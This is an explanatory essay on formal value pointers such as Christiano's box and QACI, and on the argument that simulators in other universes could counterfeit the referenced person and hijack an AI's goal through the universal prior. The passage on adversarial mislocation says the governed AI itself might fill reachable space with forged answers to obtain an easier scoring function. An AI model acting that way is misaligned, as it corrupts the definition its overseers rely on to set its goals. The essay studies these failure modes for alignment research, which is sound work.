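# Defenses against counterfeit humans in formal definitions of a person's judgment

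## How can mathematics point at one person, and what is a counterfeit of that person?

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition that picks out a particular person and sets an AI's goal to be whatever that person would conclude after long reflection in good conditions. It is one version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes this approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly. Nobody has a complete list of what they care about, but a person can describe a way of finding out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its writer would judge that world to be after idealized reflection.

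A definition like this can fix an answer that nobody can work out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the idea, compares such an answer to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but which nobody could ever count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number well. An AI whose goal is a pointer would likewise estimate what the person would conclude and act on the estimate.

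A formula cannot contain a human being, so a mathematical pointer to a person begins with data, such as a record of their behavior or a file on their computer. It then searches for the simplest programs that reproduce the data, on the assumption that the person will appear somewhere in what those programs compute. The referenced person is the human the designers mean. A counterfeit is anything else that fits the identifying data and so supplies some or all of the pointer's answer. The most worrying counterfeits are deliberate imitations run by agents with a great deal of computing power. Such an imitation matches the person in every recorded detail, but gives the answer those agents want to the one question that matters.

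### Programs as hypotheses

A string of bits, run as a program on a general-purpose computer, counts as a hypothesis about where some data came from if its output begins with that data. Usually a great many programs qualify. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of predicting what a human will type next. One program simulates the human and their immediate surroundings. Another simulates the whole Earth and checks what that particular human types, and a third simulates the entire universe. All three can match what the human has typed so far.

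The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of seeing data that begin with the string x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. The description length of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

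Learning from data then means discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data and rescaling the weights of the rest so that they sum to one. The probability that y comes next, given x, is M(xy)/M(x).

Suppose the data are 0101 and, for simplicity, only three programs print them: A with 10 bits, B with 12 and C with 13. Their weights are 1/1024, 1/4096 and 1/8192, a ratio of 8:2:1, so A gets 73% of the probability, B 18% and C 9%. If A prints 0 next while B and C print 1, the forecast is a 73% chance of 0. If a 1 appears, A is ruled out despite being the shortest, and B and C split the probability two to one.

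The ratio between two programs' weights depends only on the difference in their lengths. A 1,000-bit program outweighs a 1,010-bit program by about a thousand to one, just as a 10-bit program outweighs a 20-bit program, and a difference of 20 bits means about a million to one. For a pointer, the difference that matters is the description-length gap between the real-person hypothesis and its best counterfeit rival. The real-person hypothesis is a program that computes our world, or the person's brain, and reads off the referenced person. Weights add up, so 1,024 separate counterfeits that are each ten bits longer than the real-person hypothesis together match its weight.

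Description length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most the size of a translator between the two. In forecasting a long stream of data, this difference soon stops mattering, because the data rule out the programs that the choice of language favored. But if two programs fit all the data there will ever be, the choice of language continues to affect their relative odds. With a hundred-bit translator, switching languages could turn overwhelming odds for one program into overwhelming odds for the other.

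### Two pointers

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He added that he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The proposal has two parts, which Christiano described again later in *What is paul-boxing?*, after a reader asked what to call it. One part puts a human in a box and takes "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". This means recording what reaches the person and how they respond, discarding every program that gets any response wrong, and favoring the shorter programs among those that remain. The other part, which he calls explicit extrapolation, places the modeled person in a favorable imaginary environment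 and works out what they would do there. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the modeled brain spending centuries thinking about the nature of the good, with the AI adopting whatever utility function the brain arrives at.

That essay raises several objections to the plan. For example, a model of a brain has to include hunger or leave it out, and the choice may change the ethics that emerge. Somebody also has to choose whose brain to model and how long to run the model. These objections are serious, but they apply even when the pointer has found its person. Counterfeits enter one step earlier, during the search for the simplest model. Christiano came to regard the box as mostly superseded, and the extrapolation as probably the more important of his two ideas.

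The second pointer is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, which Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal devised. The method is to find a file in the world and work out what would have happened if the file had been different, rather than to model a brain from recordings. In Leake's dialogue explaining the procedure, someone generates a very large random file, perhaps several gigabytes, on a computer, and the person reads it straight away. In reality the file will look like noise, and nothing further happens. If it had contained a readable question, the person would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer in a form that can be identified mathematically.

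The formal definition relies on a real person's standing disposition to answer. It considers programs that compute whole worlds, searches them for the random file, replaces the file with a question, runs the altered world forward and reads off the answer. The first question is how to score well the actions an AI might take. A week is short for that, so the person may reply with a formula that passes a further question, with notes, to a later self, who may do the same. Long chains and branching networks of these weeks give the person time for long reflection. The result is a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for the action with the highest score.

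QACI uses all the candidates for the file's location rather than picking the best one. The simplest version of the final step in Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* averages the scoring functions from all the candidate locations, weighted by how well each one qualifies. (Their measure of simplicity differs a little from the universal prior and also penalizes programs for running time.) A counterfeit can therefore decide the outcome without holding most of the weight. Suppose the real person has 70% of the weight and scores two actions at 0.9 and 0.8, while a counterfeit with 30% scores them at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.63 and 0.86, so the AI takes the action that the counterfeit favors. Leake and Persson also suggest replacing the average with a bargaining rule to weaken threats between scoring functions, but they mark the choice as unsettled.

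### From a world to the data

A program that computes our whole universe may be quite short if the laws of physics and the starting conditions are simple. But the data are only a tiny part of what it computes. To count as a hypothesis about the data, the program also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where the data are in the modeled world and how they are encoded. For example, the rule might pick out a particular drive in a particular laboratory and specify how to read its magnetized regions as ones and zeros.

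Bridge rules take bits to specify, and those bits count toward the description-length gap. Naming one of N equally likely places takes about log₂ N bits. Naming one millisecond in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 69 bits, and specifying position and encoding takes more. Cleverer rules can use fewer bits, for instance by looking for the first place where a conspicuous pattern occurs. But anyone able to make their own copy of the data more conspicuous than the original could exploit such a rule.

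In its usual form, induction with the universal prior tries to explain only the data stream. This reflects a more general habit of thought. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning, traditional models of rational action separate the agent cleanly from its environment, as though it acted on the world from the outside. Such a reasoner is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. Its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it judges programs only by how well they reproduce the data stream. It therefore makes no difference whether the stream comes from a human in a laboratory or from an output port on a machine that simulates the laboratory, as long as the bits are the same.

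Christiano's box has this feature in a simple form, since any program that reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs is eligible to be "the person". QACI has less of it. Leake wants the AI to look at a whole universe from above and find itself somewhere inside, and the programs that QACI uses to find files serve as bridge rules. However, QACI still searches over all sorts of computed worlds and identifies the right one by whether it contains certain strings of bits. A physicalist agent would depart further from the Cartesian picture, because its hypotheses describe a world and the computations running in it with no privileged viewpoint.

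### Three ways to find the wrong thing

A pointer can pick out the wrong thing without anyone intending it. Leake calls such cases naive mislocations and gives the example of "boltzmann blobs", copies of the file that arise from random fluctuation with no person nearby to read them. A more ordinary example would be a search that settles on a backup of the file. The person never opens the backup, so swapping a question into it doesn't affect them, and whatever the search then returns as an answer is junk. Leake hopes that such junk averages out while the real person's judgment, which consistently favors one direction, does not. This is reasonable if the junk has no consistent bias, but nobody has proved that.

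Christiano argues that if minds are fragile, a person is easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and the data rule it out. This answers the worry that a small accidental error would make a simulation of a person useless, but it doesn't help against a rival that deliberately reproduces every recorded observation.

Hostile copies inside our own world are rivals of that kind. The program has the right physics and history, but the bridge rule leads to a forgery. Leake describes how an AI that exists after the question might fill all the space and time it can influence with correctly marked answers, so that the search finds those instead of the person's. The forger could be the AI that the pointer is supposed to govern, since an easy scoring function would make that AI's task easier. It could also be another AI on Earth or a distant alien civilization.

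A stranger kind of counterfeit is a hostile simulation in another hypothesized universe. The program computes a universe that may have nothing in common with ours. Agents in that universe simulate our world, or the part of it that produces the identifying data, and send the result to a place that a short bridge rule can find. The output matches the identifying data exactly, but when the pointer's question arrives, the simulators substitute their own answer. These simulators need not exist in any ordinary sense, because the universal prior gives weight to every program that prints the data, including this one. Whether that weight could ever exceed the weight of the real-person hypothesis is a separate question.

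Leake groups both kinds of hostile case as adversarial mislocation, and expects unfriendly alien superintelligences and AIs from Earth to account for most of it. It helps to distinguish the two kinds because a forger in our own universe has to work within our history, where there is a fact about whether the person's answer came before the forger's. Simulators in another universe write the history that their simulation contains, including its timestamps. The category depends on which universe the program computes, so aliens in our galaxy who simulate the Earth count as forgers within our world.

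An accurate simulation run without an ulterior purpose does little harm. If a historian in another universe ran a faithful copy of the referenced person and let it answer undisturbed, the pointer would still yield the intended answer. The harm comes from an imitation that matches the person exactly wherever there is data but differs from them where there is none.

Some people doubt that this should be called an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this doubt, which its author once held and then partly gave up. On this view, if the universal prior takes seriously the possibility of being in a simulation, perhaps that is simply good reasoning, and we should take it seriously too. This objection has some force for forecasting but much less for a pointer, because the designers want the judgment of one particular human. They would still get somebody else's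 judgment, even if there were an excellent argument that most copies of the data sit inside simulations.

### An answer that nobody checks

A forecasting system can eliminate a bad hypothesis when new data contradicts it, a remedy that pointers lack. In the example with 0101, program A led by a wide margin until a single digit eliminated it. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that this protection remains even in a cut-down version of the universal prior that considers only programs up to some fixed length and running time. Such a forecaster's error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any efficient predictor among its hypotheses by at most a limited amount.

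If a program of 1,000 bits predicts the data perfectly, a forecaster using the full universal prior has a total loss of at most 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of 1/1024 to something that then happens adds ten bits to its loss, so it can be that badly wrong at most a hundred times, whatever simulators do.

Arbital's *We can imagine two regimes* considers an AI that is 99.999% convinced it is in a simulation and could therefore make tens of thousands of errors. The text calls this a dire prospect but classes it as a failure of learning, because one would hope the AI had learned the general lesson after finding a hundred times that it was not in a simulation.

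People can also arrange to check predictions against the real person. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that answers questions by predicting what a person would say, but actually asks the person a random 1% of the time. If a hostile hypothesis controls the predictions and they differ from the person's answers on 500 questions, the chance that none of those questions is checked is 0.99^500, or under 1%. If they differ only on one decisive question, the chance that it goes unchecked is 99%.

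With a formal value pointer the chance is 100%, because the decisive question is hypothetical. The centuries of reflection in Christiano's proposal never take place. In QACI the file on the computer really is noise, the person sees this, and no week of thinking follows. All the data that could distinguish a counterfeit from the person arrive before the question comes up, and limiting the total number of mistakes doesn't help when a single mistake is enough. In the QACI dialogue the AI takes one action and halts, and Leake expects that action to be building and launching a better AI.

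## Why might a counterfeit outweigh the real person?

The argument for the counterfeit is that its program can be shorter than the honest one, even though a hostile simulation seems to need a second universe, inhabitants, and a reason for them to imitate somebody in ours, in addition to everything in the honest program. According to this argument, the inhabitants and their motives add nothing to the program's length, and their intelligence shortens its bridge rule because they can work out for themselves whom to imitate.

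Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, raised this problem for mathematical definitions of a human that rely on the shortest program. He warned that an agent with far greater resources could simulate the experiment that records the person and control its result without the person noticing. In 2016 he extended the argument to anyone who bases an important decision on the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) filled in the steps of the argument and gave rough numbers for them. A prior is malign in this sense if agents with their own goals control a substantial share of its predictions.

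### How simulators could take over a prediction

Some universes take very few bits to describe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. In a suitable language, the rules fit into six bytes. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern and two for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, for a total of roughly 16 bytes. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) as a reasonable range for describing a universe that produces agents.

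The starting pattern is the least certain part of this estimate. A pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and in a variant called HighLife, a pattern of twelve can copy itself. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody has shown that a pattern in an eight-by-eight box would lead to it. But the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so evolution can run for any length of time without making the program longer.

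Some of the agents must then take an interest in other universes. If they discover that their physics is simple, they will realize that a short program computes their world, and that their behavior therefore has weight in the universal prior. This lets them influence anyone elsewhere who uses the prior to make decisions. Xu expects them to care most about decisions that hand over resources or power, such as which program somebody should write and run next. A formal value pointer would be about as attractive a target as possible. Xu considers a very similar case, in which a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future, and he expects the resulting function to represent some simulated universe.

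One universe of simulators is enough for a counterfeit to outweigh the real person, even if most agents don't behave like this. That universe must be simple relative to the other programs that fit the data equally well.

The agents can have influence only if they control the part of their universe that a program reads. Xu illustrates this with a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron around, but the program is too complicated to have much weight. Agents who understood their own physics could do better by ranking the possible rules for reading their world by length, then writing their message in the places that the shortest rules read. Since weight halves with each extra bit, a few simple places might carry most of the available influence.

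The agents then copy their target's data faithfully until the prediction they care about comes up.

### Why the malice adds no bits

A program that imitates the person and later betrays them is longer than one that only imitates them if the betrayal is part of the program's text. For example, adding an instruction to answer differently after a certain date would make the real-person hypothesis longer by the bits needed for the date and the false answer.

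Xu replies that the dangerous programs contain no instruction to predict well and then cheat. They consist of some physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The agents appear only when the program runs, and they decide to behave this way because it serves their goals. Similarly, a program that computed our universe from the Big Bang would produce chess, even though its code wouldn't mention chess.

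However, the less probable this behavior is, the less weight it carries. If only one in a thousand universes of a given length contains agents who attempt it, the attempts have a thousandth of the weight, which is equivalent to ten extra bits. Christiano considers ten bits small. Critics point out that several such steps are needed, since the agents must become interested in other universes, guess how a program reads their world, and spend resources on a project whose success they can never observe. Five steps at one in a thousand each would add 50 bits, which is small compared with the length of a universe but not compared with the difference in length between two programs.

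### The influence update

Simulators can't imitate everything. If they divide their effort equally among N targets, each target's data gets 1/N of their weight, which has the same effect as lengthening their program by log₂ N bits. Dropping some targets lets them put more weight on the rest. The advantage they gain by concentrating on the priors and decisions that matter to them is called the influence update.

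No method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible worlds, so simulators can only gain in some worlds by losing in others. Xu argues that they would willingly give up many worlds, including lifeless universes, worlds where nobody acts on the prior, and worlds whose programming language makes the simulators' own universe long to describe. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. The first factor contributes 20 to 30 bits and the second about 10, for a total influence update of 30 to 40 bits. Xu says he is unsure of the first factor, and the second is no more certain.

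Simulators don't choose the language that a pointer's designers use, but every language makes some universes short to describe, and agents in those universes have the most reason to target people who use it. Changing the language therefore changes who the likely attackers are. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that an unlucky or hostile choice of language can make AIXI, an idealized agent that acts on the universal prior, misbehave drastically. A pointer is closer to this case than to ordinary prediction because it gets no later data to correct a bad choice of language.

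Xu also estimates that the facts identifying an important decision, including who is making it and with which version of the prior, amount to at least a million bytes. He argues that any program consistent with this much data must be at least a million bytes long, so the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed to describe a universe are negligible by comparison. This argument is less persuasive than it looks because the real-person hypothesis has to reproduce the same data. Information that neither program can derive from its physics adds the same length to both, so the odds stay the same. Xu concedes that his estimate may have the reasoning backwards.

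### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the parts of the argument fit together.

| Part of the program | Real-person hypothesis | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Output channel in the simulators' universe | none | 100 bits |
| Finding the person | 500 bits | 250 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 800 bits |

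The counterfeit's program must describe the simulators' physics, which is slightly more complicated than ours, and specify where in their universe to read the output. But it needs so many fewer bits to single out the target that it is still 100 bits shorter than the honest program. This gives the counterfeit about 10³⁰ times the weight of the real person. A hard-coded traitor, made by adding 60 bits to the honest program for a date and a false answer, would be 960 bits long and would hardly matter.

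The argument depends on the 250 bits. An honest bridge rule that uses coordinates has to distinguish the person from every other place, including empty space. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁶ cubic centimeters, so specifying one of them takes 288 bits, plus more for the time and the encoding. Simulators can skip the empty space and choose only among people. If there were 10²² inhabited planets with eight billion people each (also invented numbers), specifying one person would take only 106 bits, about 180 fewer. Simulators could save more bits by considering only people who are doing something important.

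Xu's two factors would not be enough by themselves to make the counterfeit outweigh the real person. If the influence update saved 40 bits and nothing else saved any, the simulators would need 460 bits to find the person. The counterfeit's program would then total 1,010 bits, 110 more than the real person's. The two programs tie when the simulators need 350 bits to find the person.

An honest program could also find the person with a cleverer rule than coordinates, such as searching for places where living things store large files, or where somebody is using the universal prior to make an important decision. It would make the influence update directly, so it would contain no agents with a reason to betray anyone. If such a rule reduced the number of bits needed to find the person from 500 to 300, the honest program would total 700 bits and beat the counterfeit by 100.

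Christiano doubts that an honest rule can be so short. It would have to define, in the language of physics, what a decision is and what makes one important, and perhaps describe the universal prior as well. Simulators understand these things without the program's help. Critics reply that the idea takes only a sentence to explain, and that a program that evolves a civilization to carry it out reliably may be longer. Nobody has written out either program in full, so this disagreement rests on intuitions about their lengths. It is probably the most important disagreement in the argument, because whether the counterfeit outweighs the real person depends on it.

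### A trillion copies of the same planet

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes in full a comparison by Wei Dai that relies on the number of copies instead of clever targeting. Two universes have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. One contains Predictoria, a planet where somebody makes predictions with the universal prior. The other contains Adversaria, a civilization that has colonized its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each simulation could be a full physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden machines that can influence crucial events.

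Writing K(x) for the description length of x, and K(x | P) for the extra bits x requires once P is known, the two hypotheses have these lengths:

Real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | P) + K(location of the planet)

One simulation: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | P) + K(location of the simulation)

The laws are the same, and neither set of starting conditions has any obvious reason to be longer. If the locations also take about as many bits to specify, each simulation has roughly the weight of the real planet, and a trillion of them together have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. Dai notes that many civilizations may never run such simulations. But if only one in a thousand does, the simulations lose about ten of those bits and still outweigh the real planet.

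This counting works if a location is a set of coordinates in a universe of a given size, since each copy is then as easy to specify as the original. It fails if the honest program has a shorter way to specify the real planet. A trillion copies can contribute at most forty bits, and a modest improvement in the honest bridge rule could cancel that advantage.

Dai also addresses the worry that simulators use up their weight whenever they intervene. A simulation that departs from the true history drops out once the true data contradict it. The simulators can then stop it and use the computing power for a new copy that has matched the real planet so far, so their total weight relative to the real planet need not fall over time.

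### Whether simulators could know enough

The argument depends on the simulators knowing a lot, but they live inside a computation and can't observe its output. If the rule that reads their world prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short rule prints a 0 instead. Critics conclude that whatever the simulators do, they don't know what message they are sending, and that the supposedly special places in their universe have no known connection to the output.

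Part of this objection has a good answer. Suppose the target's data so far are 0110 and the simulators want the next digit to be 1, so they write 01101. A rule that swaps the digits turns this into 10010, which disagrees with the data at the first digit, so the pointer discards that program. Simulators who guess the rule wrongly therefore lose influence, but they never push the prediction in the opposite direction. They can also write the same message in many places and formats to suit many possible rules.

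The objection also requires that the simulators' guesses about how programs read their world have a greater total weight than the rules that read the real data. Christiano thinks they would, by a very wide margin, because an ordinary recording device sits in an arbitrary place and stores data in an arbitrary format, while simulators can choose the places and formats that short rules are most likely to pick out. The worked example allows 100 bits for specifying the output channel. A critic who thought it took 250 bits would conclude that the counterfeit loses by 50 bits.

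A different difficulty is that nobody can compute the universal prior. Its exact values depend on which programs ever print the data, and no program can settle this in every case. Simulators inside a computable universe therefore can't simulate someone who uses the exact prior. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but anyone who wants answers in a reasonable time will choose one that favors fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves and makes predictions is extremely slow. On this view, the simulators can influence only the exact prior, whose use they can't foresee.

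Self-reference is also a problem. If the simulated decision maker runs many programs, one of them may be the simulators' own universe, which contains the simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, so the simulators could never catch up with their own present this way.

Defenders of the argument reply that prediction doesn't require exact simulation. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can often guess which of the ten it will trust without building a replica of the government. This example shows that simulators might manage with a rough understanding, but it doesn't show that a rough understanding is enough when a single wrong bit eliminates them.

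The uncomputability objection is weaker for a formal value pointer, because the person who provides the identifying data never evaluates the prior. Somebody records the person's behavior, or saves a random file on a computer, and writes down a definition. A program can reproduce these events without calculating anything uncomputable, and the history it has to simulate contains no copy of the simulators' universe. The difficulty returns when the AI has to estimate which answer the definition picks out. If the AI can't guess what the simulators want, they may fail to get it, but the AI would still not be following the referenced person.

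The work could also take too much computing power to be worth doing. The simulators must survey possible universes, find the important decisions and reproduce the relevant data exactly, when they could use the same computing power for things they value at home. Xu replies that much of this work can be done once for many targets, and that civilizations with very large computers might find simpler universes easy to predict. He allows that the work would take more computing power if a decision depended on precise historical details.

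### Wyeth's change of mind and his remaining doubts

Cole Wyeth, the author of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, originally thought that the universal prior would reject the simulators' story as an unnecessary complication. He changed his mind partly after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, above all with Sam Eisenstat. What moved him was that induction with the universal prior does not expect to be running on a computer. As far as the prior is concerned, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Data that come from a robot's sensors or a person's surroundings are therefore a surprise that costs bits to explain, and simulators who care only about decision makers explain it cheaply. (The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy makes a related diagnosis, that the fault lies in Cartesian reasoning generally.)

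Wyeth compares the argument to one that a follower of Descartes might give for believing in God. It's unlikely that I would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in me. He had assumed that good induction would reject this reasoning, and now believes that the universal prior would take it more seriously than people should. He still lists a number of things that have to go right for Adversaria:

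- Its physics must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without special instructions. A program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to point at the real decision maker directly.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, since naming a very late moment may take too many bits. (Abram Demski pointed this out to him.)
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake.
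- They need enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other would-be simulators, although computable universes may have trouble reasoning about one another.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need to run far more simulations to include it. Its predictor must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

The timing requirement is less demanding than it seems. Xu points out that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a short rule can start reading at a late moment if that moment is a round number, and simulators can wait for it. An honest program has to start late too, because the referenced person doesn't exist at the beginning of the universe. The second item on the list is more serious because it puts the counterfeit in direct competition with a short honest rule for finding intelligent beings. This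 is the same unresolved comparison as in the worked example.

Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" Even if Adversaria meets every requirement, he doesn't expect it to beat the alternatives by much at first, and he expects it to lose weight over time. He argues that only a limited number of moments are simple enough to single out as pivotal, so they become rarer as history goes on, and that a predictor that passes many of them without interference should learn that it isn't in that sort of simulation. But he admits that this could take many years.

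A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asks for at least a rough count of simulators and their targets, which neither side has provided. This means estimating how many universes of simulators there are among programs up to a given length, and how many people use the prior for important decisions among programs up to some other length. The reviewer thinks verbal arguments can't settle whether there are enough simulators for all the targets without these estimates.

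### Why more data may not help

John Wentworth, who also reviewed Xu's account, argues that enough data rules the simulators out. With a lot of data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in every computable world. Simulators can therefore keep their weight only by predicting correctly, which leaves them no freedom to pursue anything else, even in worlds where their program is short. Wentworth proposes giving the predictor plenty of data before asking it for anything, though no one can compute how much would be enough.

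Wentworth adds that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world that responds to the universal prior's predictions isn't computable. If predictions influence events, a forecast that would otherwise be false can come true because it was made, so the data no longer count against it. He therefore sees malign simulators as a symptom of a more general difficulty with reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, and expects the simulators to stop being a problem once somebody solves that difficulty.

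In a comment under the same account, Christiano replies that malign behavior requires only that the predictor gets no feedback on some important decisions and that the simulators can recognize them. The simulators can then predict perfectly everywhere else and cheat only on those decisions. Wentworth accepts much of this and explains feedback as the ability to tell which answer is right for any class of questions the simulators could recognize, which would let designers include such questions in the training data. Christiano adds that designers would also have to find the dangerous questions in advance or be able to recover after getting one wrong.

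A pointer's hypothetical question meets both conditions, because it never gets feedback and is easy to recognize from its appearance in the definition itself. The designers can't train on similar questions either, because asking the person a different question for a week is a real event that simulators can copy faithfully. In the worked example, another year of recordings, or even another thousand years, would leave the counterfeit at 800 bits and the real person at 900 if each program's physics already produces the new data.

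In the same discussion, however, Christiano says that a malign universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The danger arises when a reasoner is much weaker than the agents its hypotheses describe, a situation designers would want to avoid for other reasons. He also suggests that an AI could escape part of the problem by using induction only to work out how its actions affect something it already values. But he thinks an AI remains open to attack if its values are themselves defined by applying the universal prior to its experiences, "e.g. by learning a human".

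More data can still put the simulators at a disadvantage if it is hard enough to reproduce. Christiano concedes that if an exact simulation of history takes a great deal of computation, and the data depend on historical details that no shortcut can predict, the universal prior might be harmless after conditioning on real data. In that case, the difficulty of computing the identifying data would matter more than the quantity.

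## Can unguessable data or time order tie the pointer to the real person?

The designers of a pointer choose the data that identify the person, so they can choose data that are hard to fake. Anchoring data are data that someone places with the person, or records from them, so that the pointer can identify that person. The simplest example is a long random key. Nobody can guess the key before it exists, and learning it later doesn't help if the pointer counts only what happened before a certain moment. QACI relies on both protections, and its formulas show how they are supposed to work.

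### How QACI finds a file

QACI represents the history of a world as a series of world-states, each describing everything that exists at one moment. To find a file in a world-state, it uses pairs of programs. One program, f, splits the world-state into the file's contents and everything else. The other, g, builds a world-state from some contents and everything else.

Suppose the whole world consisted of the eight bits 10110010, and the file were the first four, 1011. Then f would return the pair (1011, 0010). Given the pair (0110, 0010), g would return 01100010, which is the world as it would be with 0110 in the file.

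Leake and Persson give every such location a weight. Written as an ordinary sum, their formula is:

Loc(α, δ, b, ξ)(γ) = Σ K⁻(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2^(−n) · S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / [R(g, (b′, τ)) + R(f, g(b′, τ))]

On the left, α is the starting state of a universe, including the rules for running it forward. The file is b, and n is its length in bits. The distribution δ determines which world-states to search and how much weight each has, and ξ is information that several searches can share, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop. The function γ represents the file's location. It takes any n-bit string and returns the world-state with that string in place of the file.

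The sum covers every pair of programs f and g, every eligible world-state ω, and every n-bit string b′ that could replace the file. Here τ is everything in ω except the file. A pair counts only if f finds the file in ω, so that f(ω) = (b, τ), and can also recover any other string that g puts there. For each f, the eligible world-states are those with the highest δ among the ones where f finds the file.

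The factors in the sum have the following meanings:

- K⁻(f, g | ξ) is the simplicity of the two programs, given the shared information. In the definition that Leake and Persson suggest, a program of |i| bits that produces its result in t steps contributes 1/(2^|i| · (t+1))². Each extra bit therefore divides the weight by four, where the universal prior would divide it by two.
- δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state, which is lower for later states.
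- 2^(−n) makes all possible replacements equally likely, so that the sum averages over them.
- S, which Leake and Persson call SimilarPasts, measures how much history the original world-state shares with the altered one. It is high if some earlier state could easily have led to both.
- R is the number of steps a program takes on a given input. A pair of programs that needs a million steps gets a millionth of the weight it would get for one step, which is equivalent to about 20 bits in the universal prior.

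The shared history matters because f and g could otherwise agree on a strange code in which changing the file also changes the rest of the world. A file from a quantum random number generator suits this test well because, on the many-worlds view of quantum physics, every possible outcome occurs on some branch of history. A world with a readable question in the file is then another branch with the same past.

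An earlier draft, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, used a looser version of these functions that would return garbage in nearly every other world, in the hope that the successful cases would outweigh the failures. The later formula gives low weight to many of these failures, but it tests a location mainly on noise, because almost none of the possible n-bit replacements are readable. A counterfeit that behaves correctly when the file contains noise and cheats when it contains a question would lose almost nothing in this average.

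Running time also affects δ. Leake and Persson weight each step of a universe's history by the inverse square of its step number, so a state reached after ten times as many steps has about a hundredth of the weight. Leake rejects an exponential penalty because it would treat anything that takes a long time to compute as practically nonexistent.

### From the file to a score

QACI uses the same formula to find four pieces of data: a random file q, the person's answer, and two large collections of observations, μ₁ and μ₂, that help to identify our world. Leake and Persson suggest that the observations include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and an explanation of the whole plan. Somebody collects μ₁ before q exists, and μ₂ after q exists but before launching the AI.

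The weight of a scoring function u is then:

W(u) = Σ P(α) · K⁻(ξ) · Loc(μ₁) · Loc(μ₂) · Loc(q) · A(u)

P(α) is the weight of the starting state, and K⁻(ξ) is the simplicity of the shared information. The three Loc factors are the weights of particular locations for the observations and the file. QACI searches for μ₁ anywhere in the universe's history, and for μ₂ and q in the futures of the world-state that contains μ₁. A(u) is the share of answers from that file location that express u.

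To find A(u), QACI puts the question q′ into the file and searches the futures of the altered world-state. The weight of an answer π is the sum of Loc(α, δ′, Sign(π, q′), ξ)(γ) over all locations γ, where δ′ covers those futures and Sign attaches a tag to the answer.

Specifying several locations together takes fewer bits if they share information through ξ. If each of the four took 500 bits, and 300 of those described how to read the same kind of computer, sharing that description would cut the total from 2,000 bits to 1,100. Simulators benefit in the same way if they keep all four in one format.

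Leake and Persson rescale the answers from each file location so that their shares sum to one. They do this so that the real location doesn't lose weight if a good answer is complicated. But rescaling also helps useless locations. If changing a forgotten copy of the file leads to no real answer, only to an accidental match with a weight of 10^(−50), that location still gets a full vote. Leake's hope that accidental mislocations average out must therefore hold for these votes too.

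### What a random key rules out

The file Leake has in mind would be several gigabytes long, but a 2,048-bit key illustrates the principle with smaller numbers. The following calculation is not from Leake and Persson, and its numbers are assumptions.

A 2,048-bit string unrelated to the key matches it with probability 2^(−2048). If our history contains 10^120 (about 2^399) places where such a string could occur, the expected number of accidental matches is 2^399 × 2^(−2048), or about 2^(−1649). Even a 500-bit key would give an expected number of about 2^(−101), so accidental copies of the key are practically impossible.

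A program can also create a match by combining unrelated bits with a stored pattern chosen to turn them into the key. But the pattern has to be as long as the key, which makes the program at least 2,048 bits long, compared with 500 bits for the honest bridge rule in the earlier example.

The key does not protect against copies that are connected to it, such as backups. The calculation also takes our history as given, but a pointer has to pick out that history from all the others that programs could compute.

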